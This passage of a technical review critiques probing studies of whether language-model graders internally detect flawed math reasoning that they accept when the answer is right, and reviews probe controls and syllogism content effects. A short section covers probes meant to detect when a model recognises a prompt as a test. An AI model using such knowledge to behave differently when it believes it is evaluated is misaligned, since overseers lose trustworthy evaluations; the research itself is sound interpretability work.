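"Linearly inseparable" also has a strict meaning, which is that no flat boundary separates the valid solutions from the invalid ones. Some boundary will almost always separate the training data, so the claim must be that training the probe didn't produce a boundary that also separated held-out solutions. That is a weaker result because it depends on the number of examples, the penalty on large weights and the mix of flaws. A direction that detects shuffled steps might be useless for detecting missing premises, and a single probe has to use one direction for both.

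### The dynamic probe

The static and oracle probes use activations only up to the point where the evaluation begins. To follow the evaluation, Sun and colleagues took activations after every 10% of the tokens in the grader's chain of thought. They trained these probes on Groups A and C, as before, and chose the best layer for each point. Since information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, one pass over the finished chain gives the same activations as stopping the model at each point would.

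For GPT-oss-20B, the probe's estimate of the reasoning's validity stayed near 1 for Group A and near 0 for Group C throughout the evaluation. For Group B, it began near 0.5 and climbed steadily to above 0.8 just before the verdict. In the Qwen models too, the probes generally classed Group B with Group A, and did so more firmly as the evaluation went on. The probes' accuracy on held-out solutions from Groups A and C was between 75% and 90%, depending on the model.

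Sun and colleagues interpret the climb as the answer overriding the reasoning. In their view, the grader starts with an ambiguous representation of the flawed solution, finds that the answer is right, and gradually shifts to representing the whole solution as valid. This fits the chains of thought in which graders mention something odd and then dismiss it. If this interpretation is right, answer confirmation bias affects how the model represents the solution as well as what it writes.

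The probing results alone can't show that the answer is responsible for the climb, because every solution in Groups A, B and C ends in the correct answer. In Group C, the probe's output stays "invalid" throughout even though the answers are correct. Attributing the climb to the answer requires changing the answer, which the researchers did in their patching experiments.

It's also unclear whether the model overrode anything. An override suggests that the model first represented the reasoning as invalid and then lost that representation, but the average for Group B starts at 0.5. Half of the solutions may start near 0 and rise to 1, in which case the model does reverse an initial detection of the flaw. Or nearly all of them may start around 0.5, in which case the model reaches a judgment without reversing an earlier one. The curves of individual solutions would distinguish the two.

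Sorting the solutions by their final verdict makes a rise likely in any case. If a grader is undecided about 100 flawed solutions, with a probe reading of 0.5 for each, and eventually accepts 50 of them for unrelated reasons, the readings for those 50 will rise as it approaches its verdict, while the readings for the rest will fall. The average for the accepted solutions will then climb even though the answer played no special role. This effect can't fully explain the results for GPT-oss-20B, because Group C is already near 0 at the first checkpoint, so the probe already distinguishes many of the eventual rejections there. But it could explain much of the climb in Group B.

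### Comparison with "Reasoning Theater"

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also tracked a probe's predictions through chains of thought, but they compared them with what the text had revealed so far. They gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B and trained probes to predict each model's final answer. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same partial chains of thought and either identify the option the original model had settled on or indicate that the text didn't yet show one.

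On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before Gemini could. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe had assigned one option a probability of more than 90% before any of this, and that probability didn't change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started much lower. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at about the same rate as Gemini, so the written reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer. For GPT-oss-120B, the two rates were further apart, but still closer than on MMLU-Redux.

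Group B's curve resembles the GPQA pattern more than the MMLU one, since it starts in the middle and moves gradually. But the VAIR experiments don't compare the probe's curve with what the grader has written. If a grader has already written that 25 is right and that the steps look fine, a rise in the probe's output at that point shows nothing that a reader of the chain of thought couldn't see. A rise well before such sentences would be much better evidence of a hidden shift.

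The two studies also used different probes. Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and then combine the activations. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the authors work, reports that the best of these reached 87.98% accuracy on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all positions. Linear probes on single tokens reached at most 31.85%, where chance is 25%. The dynamic probes in the VAIR experiments are also linear and read one token at a time. Their task is easier because they choose between two labels that stay fixed throughout the evaluation, while the probes in the other study had to identify one of four options. Still, a probe on a single token could easily miss information that the model holds elsewhere, so a reading near 0.5 for Group B doesn't mean that the model has no better information about the flaw.

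### Probe accuracy by flaw

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues break the results down by flaw and reach a different conclusion. They again trained a probe on all three groups and compared its accuracy on held-out flawed solutions with the share that the model rejected. GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8% of shuffled solutions, while the probe identified 84.0% as invalid.

If both figures describe the same solutions, they put a lower limit on how often the probe is right where the model is wrong. Let b be the share that the model rejects and p the share that the probe flags. Even if the probe flags every solution that the model rejects, these account for only b of its flags, and the other p − b must fall on solutions that the model accepts. Accepted solutions make up 1 − b of the total. So the probe flags at least

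(p − b) / (1 − b)

of the flaws that the model misses. For GPT-oss-20B and shuffled steps, this is (84.0 − 22.8) / 77.2, or about 79%. These solutions belong to Group B, the group that was supposed to be inseparable from valid reasoning.

| Flaw | Model | Model rejects | Probe flags | Missed flaws that the probe flags, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | GPT-oss-20B | 93.7% | 97.3% | 57% |
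| | Qwen3-4B | 88.3% | 95.8% | 64% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 100.0% | 98.1% | none missed |
| Missing premises | GPT-oss-20B | 68.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 63.0% | 68.0% | 14% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 73.2% | 78.0% | 18% |
| Shuffled steps | GPT-oss-20B | 22.8% | 84.0% | 79% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 17.2% | 84.1% | 81% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85% |
| Missing step | GPT-oss-20B | 41.1% | 56.9% | 27% |
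| | Qwen3-4B | 13.7% | 65.5% | 60% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 37.5% | 70.0% | 52% |

The gap between probe and verdict is large for shuffled steps in all three models. Missing steps also show a gap, but it is much smaller in GPT-oss-20B than in the Qwen models. For missing premises, the probe and verdict figures are within five points of each other. The gap for circular solutions can only be small because the models catch most of them, and the lower limits of 57% and 64% apply to very few missed solutions.

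The figures for Qwen3-235B suggest that the researchers calculated both columns on the same held-out solutions. The model rejected exactly 50.0% of the shuffled solutions, which can't be half of all 259, since 259 is odd. Each pair of percentages also fits a single small sample: 20 and 37 out of 40 shuffled solutions, 15 and 28 out of 40 with a missing step, and 30 and 32 out of 41 with missing premises. Estimates from samples this small are imprecise. If the probe did flag 37 out of 40, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 80% to 97%.

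A more serious limitation of the table is that it covers only flawed solutions. As with the static probe, a probe could score high by calling nearly everything invalid. The probe for GPT-oss-20B isn't that extreme, since it passes 43.1% of the missing-step solutions. But if it also flags half of the sound solutions, its 56.9% on missing steps is barely better than guessing, and most of the gap for that flaw disappears. The 84.0% on shuffled steps would still be a real signal, which makes that result much more secure than the one for missing steps.

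Sun and colleagues infer from this table that the models' activations retain enough information to detect missing and shuffled steps, and that the errors arise mainly in behaviour. They suggest that the bias affects reasoning that seems moderately flawed, but not circular reasoning, which is too obviously bad. They conclude that the models really fail to detect missing premises.

That conclusion about missing premises doesn't follow from the small gap. GPT-oss-20B rejects 68.2% of these solutions and the probe flags 66.4%, but these may not be the same solutions. The probe could catch anywhere from none to all of the flawed solutions that the model accepted, which are 31.8% of the total. If the probe's flags were unrelated to the model's verdict, it would catch about 66% of them. The researchers could settle this by reporting the probe's accuracy separately for accepted and rejected solutions.

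### Reconciling the two results

The oracle probe is near chance on Group B, but a probe trained on the same three groups must flag at least 79% of the shuffled solutions in it. Pooling the error types can explain this for GPT-oss-20B. Applying the lower limits to the estimated contents of Group B implies that the probe flags at least 159 of the 200 shuffled solutions, 36 of the 134 with a missing step, 9 of the 16 circular ones and possibly none of the 82 with missing premises. The total is at least 204 out of 432, or 47%, assuming that the probe flags nearly every solution in Group C. If it flags 90% of Group C instead, the same figures imply about 59% on Group B, and either rate could look near chance in a plot.

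So the average for Group B may well be near 50%, but it combines flaws that the probe detects well with others that it detects poorly. It is therefore wrong to call the whole group inseparable from valid reasoning, because the probe can separate shuffled steps, the largest part of the group. The same calculation gives at least 60% for Qwen3-4B and 58% for Qwen3-235B, which is consistent with the finding that the oracle probes behaved differently in the Qwen models. These estimates assume that the held-out solutions have the same mix of flaws as the full dataset.

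The probes may also differ in ways that the descriptions don't reveal, such as the layer or the held-out sample. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) show how much such choices can matter. They studied wrong solutions that Qwen3 models had written. In some, one step had ruined the solution, so fresh attempts to continue from there almost never reached the right answer. Others were near misses, which the model could have rescued at any point. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on whether the final answer was right scored a random ruined solution above a random near miss with probability 0.76. For another probe, which read the same layers but was trained partly on how often fresh continuations succeeded, the probability was 0.40.

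One probe scored the ruined solutions higher than the near misses, and the other scored them slightly lower. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, and they differed in several design choices besides the labels, so Subhnil and colleagues don't attribute the reversal to the labels alone. Still, a probe that ranks one group of solutions badly doesn't show that the activations lack the information to rank it well, and this applies to VAIR too.

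The results could also be reconciled if GPT-oss-20B has information about shuffled steps before it starts its evaluation but loses it while writing. The model does have that information beforehand if the probe in the table reads the last token of the solution, as the oracle probe does. Losing it later would be an override in the full sense. The dynamic probe can't test this, because it was trained only on Groups A and C and may never have learned the direction that identifies shuffled steps. A better test would train the dynamic probe on all three groups and track its output on the shuffled solutions in Group B as the model writes its evaluation. If the output stayed at "invalid" up to the verdict, the model would still have the information but would not be using it. A change from "invalid" to "valid" would support the override account.

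If the model still represents a flaw when it gives its verdict, a developer could improve automatic grading by running a probe alongside the grader to catch flaws that the verdict misses. If the model has lost that information by the end of the evaluation, a probe there would miss the flaw too, and the developer would have to read the activations earlier or train the model differently.

Work on preferences gives some support to the idea that information survives. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports on 64 open-weight models that judged which of two responses was better. On pairs designed to mislead the judges, a small probe on a judge's activations agreed with human labels clearly more often than the judge's own verdict did. But this advantage was mostly in data where surface features strongly predicted the human labels. It largely disappeared on tasks with a scoring rubric, where those features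 weren't strong predictors. Grading VAIR solutions for validity is closer to the rubric tasks. The study also doesn't establish whether the judges used the information the probes found.

The override result comes from one preprint, and no other group appears to have replicated it. A replication using existing methods could settle much of the disagreement if it reported the probe's accuracy on Group B for each flaw and the share of sound solutions that the same probe classifies as invalid.

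## What a validity probe may be reading instead

Sun and colleagues think the probes do poorly on Group B because the correct answer distorts how the model represents the reasoning. But the probes could also fail there because they learned to predict the verdict the model was about to give, or to recognise certain kinds of flaw and the prose that comes with them.

### The coming verdict

A probe that reads the validity of the reasoning and a probe that reads only the model's verdict would give these outputs:

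| Probe reads | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sound solutions the model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | valid | invalid | invalid | valid |
| Verdict | valid | valid | invalid | invalid |

The static and dynamic probes were trained on Groups A and C, where the two rows are identical, so their training data could not separate validity from the verdict. The rows differ for Group B. A perfect verdict probe would classify every solution in that group as valid and have 0% accuracy, even if another direction in the same activations marked every flaw.

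A verdict probe would also show the climb during the evaluation, since a grader is usually closer to a decision late in its chain of thought than early on. Groups A and C would stay flat if the grader decided those cases quickly, which is plausible for sound solutions and for the circular ones that GPT-oss-20B nearly always rejects. Near the end, the grader has often already written down its decision. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use the probabilities of a judge's verdict token to find out whether the judge had seriously considered another verdict. This failed because the judge wrote its reasoning first and had already stated its decision there. A probe on the last tokens of a grader's chain of thought could likewise pick up a decision already stated in the text.

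The static probe reads the last token of the solution, before the grader has written anything, so the verdict can explain its results only if the model's activations already predict the verdict at that point. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that activations from the last token before the chain of thought predicted the yes-or-no answer the model gave after it. They made these predictions with a difference-in-means direction. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, the AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On questions about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Grading a solution seems most similar to this last task, so a grader's verdict may be only partly predictable from its activations before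 the evaluation starts.

The figures from Cox and colleagues also show that their probes followed the models' answers rather than the truth. Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A probe that read the true answers would have scored much lower. Groups A and C don't allow a test like this for the VAIR static probe, because the model is right about every solution in them, so its answers never differ from the truth.

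Linear probes can also predict whether a judge comparing two responses would change its preference if their order were swapped. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), probes on activations from before the verdict did this for all four judges tested, though the study doesn't claim that the judges use the information the probes read.

One VAIR result counts against the verdict explanation. The probe that Sun and colleagues trained on all three groups flagged at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that GPT-oss-20B had accepted, which a probe that read only the model's verdict could not do. But the override claim rests mainly on the static and dynamic probes, and nothing required those probes to distinguish validity from the verdict. The researchers could test them on the sound solutions that the model rejects, which are in the last column of the table and belong to none of the three groups. If the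 static probe classified most of these as invalid, it would be following the model's judgement even where that judgement is wrong.

### The mix of flaws

A probe that ignored the verdict could still fail on Group B, because B and C contain different flaws. By the earlier estimate for GPT-oss-20B, circular solutions make up about 42% of Group C but only 4% of Group B. The same method gives 49% and 6% for Qwen3-4B, and 39% and 0% for Qwen3-235B. It assumes that each model's rejection rates hold for the whole dataset, which may not be exactly right. Sun and colleagues report Qwen3-235B's rejection rate for circular solutions as both 100.0% and 99.1%, so some of their rates probably come from a subset. An error of a few points would still leave circular solutions much more common in Group C.

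Circular solutions are easy to recognise without following the reasoning. Gemini wrote them in pompous language, modelled on sample solutions such as one in which it is "axiomatically evident" that *x* must balance the equation. The sound solutions come from the benchmarks, and few of them are likely to read like this. A probe could therefore learn to classify pompous prose as invalid and do quite well on Groups A and C.

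How well a probe does depends on the sizes of the groups. The table below assumes that GPT-oss-20B accepted all the sound solutions and uses the earlier estimates for Groups B and C. The first three probes are hypothetical. They always flag the flaws named and classify everything else as valid.

| Probe flags | Accuracy on Groups A and C | Accuracy on Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 0% |
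| Circular solutions | 77% | 4% |
| Circular solutions and missing premises | 89% | 23% |
| (The real static probe) | about 89% | below 50% |

A probe can't reach 89% by recognising ornate prose alone, but it can if it also recognises one more kind of flaw. The third invented probe does about as well as the real one on Groups A and C but fails badly on Group B, although neither the verdict nor the answer influences it. It fails because Group B consists mostly of shuffled solutions and solutions with a missing step, which it can't detect in any group. The real probe is surely messier than this. Even the probe trained on all three groups caught only 66.4% of the missing premises. Still, a different mix of flaws can cause a drop on Group B even if the representation isn't corrupted.

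In each of the three models with published figures, the probe trained on all three groups was best at detecting circular solutions, followed by shuffled steps, missing premises and missing steps. The first two flaws are visible in the wording or order of the text. A shuffled solution may open with "So" or, like the one about Jake's 52-hour show, add 22 and 11 before either number has been explained. A missing premise leaves no sign in the solution, and a missing step mostly shortens it.

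We would expect this ranking if the probe relied on surface features, but also if some flaws were more obvious than others, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish. A probe that responds to an opening "So" is using a shortcut, but if it responds to a number that has not yet been derived, it is detecting the actual flaw.

Prose style alone doesn't explain why the dynamic probe's readings on Group B climb, because the solution's wording stays the same while the grader writes its evaluation. The coming verdict may explain the climb, and the mix of flaws may explain much of the static probe's failure.

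Researchers can measure how much of a probe's score comes from surface features. *Opening LLM Judges* did this on pairs of responses in which the better-looking one is worse. Always choosing the shorter response agreed with the human labels 79.9% of the time, only 4.7 percentage points less than the probe's 84.6%. The researchers then removed nine features, including length, position and formatting, by using a linear regression to predict the activations from them and keeping only what it could not predict. A probe on the remainder reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. Roughly half of the probe's advantage over chance therefore survived, though unmeasured features could still explain it.

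### Random labels and control tasks

When Sun and colleagues trained the static probe on random labels, its accuracy on held-out solutions fell to chance. They concluded that the original probe had isolated genuine features of reasoning. The check rules out some faults, such as having copies of the same solution in both the training and test data, or trying so many layers that one reaches 89% on noise. Either fault should have raised the random-label probe above chance too.

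Randomising the labels breaks their connection with everything, including validity, so a probe that had learned only the verdict, or only to spot ornate prose, would also fall to chance accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding comparison. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might recognise each word and remember its usual tag without using any grammatical information in the activations. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag and used it for every occurrence in the training and test data, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, so its accuracy on the control task measures how well it can predict tags by memorisation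 alone.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network probe could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave it higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

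*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task, which always gives a word the same tag. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The control can therefore be easier than the real task for reasons unrelated to the probe, which makes the gap between the two scores hard to interpret on its own.

The main concern with VAIR is that a probe may detect the kind of solution instead of its validity. VAIR has five kinds of solution, one sound and four flawed, which can be split into two groups in 15 ways. One split separates sound solutions from flawed ones. The other 14 are arbitrary. For example, one split gives the same label to circular solutions and solutions with a missing step, and the other label to everything else. If a linear probe learned the arbitrary splits as well as it learned validity,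 its success on validity would show only that the activations distinguish the five kinds.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adds a second type of control. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought recovers the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use more than position.

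Randomly swapping validity labels among VAIR solutions of the same kind would leave every label unchanged, because all circular solutions are invalid and all sound ones are valid. The control would work for a probe trained on the model's verdict, since a model accepts some shuffled solutions and rejects others.

### When the label and the source coincide

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found the same problem while studying types of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 750 tasks from three benchmarks and treated each benchmark as one "reasoning mode": LogiQA 2.0 as deduction, ARC-Challenge as induction, and αNLI, in which the model picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations, as abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the mode with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used regression to remove the benchmark,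 the number of answer options and the response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation between modes was entirely due to format.

The regression would have given this result even if Qwen3-14B did represent the three modes. Suppose one dimension of the activations encodes the mode, with values of 9, 10 and 11 for deductive tasks, 4, 5 and 6 for inductive ones, and −1, 0 and 1 for abductive ones. Each mode has its own benchmark, which for deductive tasks is LogiQA, so removing the effect of the benchmark means subtracting each mode's average: 10 from the deductive values, 5 from the inductive ones and 0 from the abductive ones. Every group is left with −1, 0 and 1, so no probe can tell the modes apart.

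Sahoo and colleagues admit that this step may have removed genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave that for later work. Their other checks provide little evidence about format. The probe was still nearly perfect when they used only the 500 tasks with four answer options, so it can work without differences in the number of options. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. It should have reached about 67%, because it could identify αNLI, the only benchmark with two options, and guess between the other two benchmarks. Something probably went wrong with that check.

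They also steered the model from one mode towards another by adding the difference between the two mean activations. This corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers they tested, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size. The p-value of 0.286 corresponds to 5 of the 20 random directions doing at least as well. But the test used no more than 15 tasks, so the eight-point difference is only about one answer, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

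So the study shows that when each "reasoning mode" has its own benchmark, a perfect probe score doesn't establish that the probe detects the mode, but it doesn't show that format explains the whole score. Likewise, a validity probe's score on VAIR doesn't establish that the probe reads validity, or that it reads only the kind of solution. Distinguishing these possibilities requires different texts rather than a statistical correction, because removing the kind of solution from the activations would ruin any validity probe, including one that did read validity.

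### A design that separates the explanations

Varying two properties independently can reveal which one a probe is detecting, as Devbunova (2026) shows in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. She studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a prompt as a test. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, which also differ in format. Her probe on Llama-3.1-8B separated the two almost perfectly, but when another model rewrote the user messages as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. After she trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, that share fell to 7.2%.

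Even the retrained probe may have learned to recognise a single dialogue dataset rather than tests, because all of its informal "test" prompts were opening lines from that dataset. To avoid this, the texts being compared should differ as little as possible except in the property of interest.

In VAIR, this means pairing each flaw with a similar change that does no harm. For Henry's bike trip, the pairs could look like this:

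| Flaw | Flawed version | Matched sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Pompous prose that asserts 25 | Equally pompous prose that calculates 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 |
| Shuffled steps | 40 − 15 appears before the line that gives 40 | The line about the second stop moves to the start, where it is just as true |
| Missing step | 40 − 15 = 25 is missing | A sentence that only repeats the question is missing |
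| Missing premise | The problem doesn't mention the 15 miles | The problem doesn't mention that Henry is on a bike |

A probe that detects validity would distinguish the two versions in each row, but one that reacts to pompous prose, unusual order or a shorter text would not.

Each version should then appear with two endings, "Answer: 25" and "Answer: 26", with everything before that line unchanged. This makes the correctness of the answer vary independently of the validity of the steps. When valid steps are followed by a wrong answer, the only error is in the answer line, so the validity label would have to exclude that line.

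Researchers could train one probe to predict validity and another to predict the verdict from the same activations. They should test the validity probe only on solutions that the model accepted, so that the verdict doesn't vary, and the verdict probe only on solutions with the same kind of flaw, so that neither validity nor flaw type varies. The second test doesn't need new texts, because by the earlier estimate GPT-oss-20B accepted about 134 of the solutions with a missing step and rejected 94. If a probe trained to separate those two sets also separated Group A from Group C about as well as the static probe does, that would strongly support the verdict explanation.

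Varying the grading prompt would also help, since the VAIR probes rely on a single one. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built difference-in-means directions for test recognition from 36 combinations of wordings placed around identical tasks. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means they point the same way. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.37. The probe's score rose with model size under some wordings and fell under others. If a validity probe works under only one grading prompt, a good part of its score may come from that prompt.

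Comparing the two endings would be most informative. If a correct answer overrides the representation of flawed reasoning, a validity probe should distinguish the flawed versions from their sound partners when the solutions end in 26, but do so less accurately when they end in 25. If the probe worked equally well for both endings, information about the flaw would still be present despite the correct answer, and the grader's mistake would have to arise somewhere else.

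## Validity and plausibility in syllogisms

Mathematics problems provide almost no valid reasoning with a wrong conclusion. Arguments about the real world can, because their premises may be false. Many studies therefore use syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as these:

- Valid, with a false conclusion: "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats."
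- Invalid, with a true conclusion: "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines."

The first argument's premises imply that every canine is both a cat and a dog, so the conclusion follows as long as at least one canine exists. The second argument's premises are only about what dogs and canines are not. If we replace "canines" with "birds", the premises stay true but the conclusion, that some dogs are birds, is false.

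### Content effects

A content effect occurs when an argument's subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on the argument's form. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not the conclusion followed from the premises. Most of them were more sensitive to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable.

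In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured the effect in ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A syllogism's two premises can combine in 64 ways, of which 27 allow a valid conclusion. For each combination, the researchers filled in ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a conclusion that is true in the real world, which they call plausible, and once with a false one. This gave 1,280 syllogisms, about 42% of them valid.

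Qwen2.5-32B, told to reply only "valid" or "invalid", judged these shares of the held-out syllogisms correctly:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.00% | 60.92% |
| Invalid | 67.50% | 98.04% |

The content effect (CE) is the average advantage that the model gets when plausibility points to the right verdict. If A is the accuracy in each cell,

CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

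= ½ [(100.00 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)] = ½ (39.08 + 30.54) = 34.81 points, or about 0.35.

A plausible conclusion therefore made a "valid" verdict about 35 percentage points more likely on average. CE would be 0 for a model that ignored plausibility and 1 for a model that judged by plausibility alone.

A valid argument with a false conclusion must also have at least one false premise. If a model rejects the argument about dogs and cats, the cause may be the premise "All canines are cats" rather than the conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the syllogisms only by their conclusions, so their measure combines the effects of false premises and false conclusions.

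When Qwen2.5-32B wrote a chain of thought before answering, its content effect (CE) fell to 0.096. Most of the remaining effect came from invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, which it still accepted about 13% of the time. Across the ten models, CE ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without a chain of thought and from −0.006 to 0.147 with one. Qwen3-32B had the smallest effect without a chain of thought, and writing one didn't reduce it.

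### Directions for the model's judgements

To find out how the models represent validity and plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues gave them a second task of judging 1,056 single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", as true or false. In both tasks, they recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer. The validity direction at a layer is the mean activation before the answer "valid" minus the mean before "invalid". The plausibility direction is the mean before "true" minus the mean before "false".

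The researchers sorted the activations by the models' answers rather than the correct ones, to study what the models treat as valid or true. The reported percentages are consistent with held-out groups of 75 and 87 valid syllogisms and 120 and 102 invalid ones. If those are the group sizes, Qwen2.5-32B called 169 syllogisms valid, of which 41 were invalid. If the model accepted the fallacy about dogs and canines, for example, that syllogism would count towards the "valid" mean. The validity direction therefore reflects the model's verdict by design, and finding it doesn't show that the model represents true validity.

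The researchers then steered the models by adding the validity direction to a model's activation when it was going to say "invalid" and subtracting it when it was going to say "valid". In early layers this changed almost nothing, while in some late layers it flipped nearly every verdict. Steering flips correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, so flipping all of them would lower Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy over the four cells from about 82% to 18%. The experiment therefore shows that the direction controls the verdict without showing that it encodes any logic.

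The validity and plausibility directions were also similar. In the layers where steering worked well, their average cosine similarity was between 0.53 and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B (one passage of the paper gives 0.48 as the lower end). For comparison, the researchers computed directions for two other tasks, judging whether a request is harmful and judging whether one term is broader or narrower than another. These directions had cosine similarities to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13.

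A cosine similarity of 0.6 means that moving an activation along one direction also moves it 60% as far along the other. If the plausibility and validity directions are about the same length, adding the plausibility direction should have more than half the effect on a validity verdict that adding the validity direction has. In nine of the ten models, steering with one direction flipped more than 75% of the verdicts on the other task in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half.

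### What the alignment explains

Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that models confuse validity with plausibility because the directions that represent them overlap. On this account, a true conclusion moves the activation towards "true" and therefore partly towards "valid". This shift may be enough to make the model accept an argument it would otherwise narrowly reject.

If so, models with more similar directions should have larger content effects. The researchers tested this with a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, using up to three wordings with and without a chain of thought. An increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of 0.056 in the content effect (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). Answering without a chain of thought was associated with an increase of 0.188. The 57 combinations come from only ten models in three families, so the relationship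 between similarity and the content effect is rather uncertain.

How the researchers computed the directions may also explain part of it. By the counts above, 67% of the syllogisms that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. Subtracting the two means therefore leaves some plausibility in the validity direction, even if the model represents the two properties separately. The amount left grows with the model's content effect. Computing each mean from equal numbers of syllogisms with plausible and implausible conclusions would remove it.

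But this can't account for most of the similarity. With a chain of thought, the two shares are 53% and 49%, so little plausibility should remain. Yet across the ten models, using a chain of thought did not significantly change the similarity (p = 0.625).

Writing a chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect without clearly changing the alignment, so alignment alone doesn't produce a large effect, though it may make a model susceptible to one. In the researchers' plots of Qwen2.5-32B, the activations for "valid" and "invalid" lie further from the boundary when the model has reasoned first. A small shift caused by a plausible conclusion would then reverse fewer verdicts.

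### A shared direction for "yes"

"Valid" and "true" are both ways of accepting something. If a model had one general direction for accepting whatever it was asked about, the validity and plausibility directions would be similar, and each would steer the model's answers on the other task. The two comparison tasks don't rule this out, because choosing between "hypernym" (a broader term) and "hyponym" (a narrower one), or between "harmful" and "harmless", isn't accepting or rejecting a claim. The tasks do make it unlikely that the similarity comes from something common to every two-way choice.

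A better test changes the question so that the model has to say "yes" to reject something. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested judgements about whether one statement follows from another in this way. They fitted a difference-in-means direction to activations just before the verdict on an affirmative question, then applied it to the negated question, where its AUROC was 0.504. The score would have stayed the same if the direction carried only the judgement, but would have fallen well below 0.5 if it carried only "yes", because the cases would have been ranked in reverse. A score near chance suggests that the direction mixes the two.

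To separate them, Jang and colleagues compared activations for the same input under different instructions. They found a small set of dimensions, typically eight, that accounted for most of the consistent differences, and removed these dimensions from the fitted direction. The AUROC on the negated question rose to 0.827, the same as for a direction fitted on that question. The interference was mainly in later layers, while intermediate layers already contained a readable judgement.

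Bertolazzi and colleagues also took their directions from the last token before the answer, and steering worked best in late layers, so the validity and plausibility directions may well both contain a component for "yes". This shared component remains a serious alternative to the explanation that models fail to separate validity from truth. Removing it from both directions and measuring their similarity again would show how much of the alignment it explains.

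In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) provide better evidence for a representation of validity that isn't just the output. They looked for the smallest set of directions at one layer that a model needs to judge simple arguments. At every token, they kept the part of the activation that lay along these directions and replaced the rest with an average from neutral text. The model had to answer "1" for valid and "2" for invalid.

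Keeping only two directions at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, or one at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B, preserved an average accuracy of 96% to 99%, including on arguments with made-up words. Removing only these directions reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%, but left the models' performance on factual questions largely intact. Those questions also used the answers "1" and "2", so the directions affect more than which digit the model outputs.

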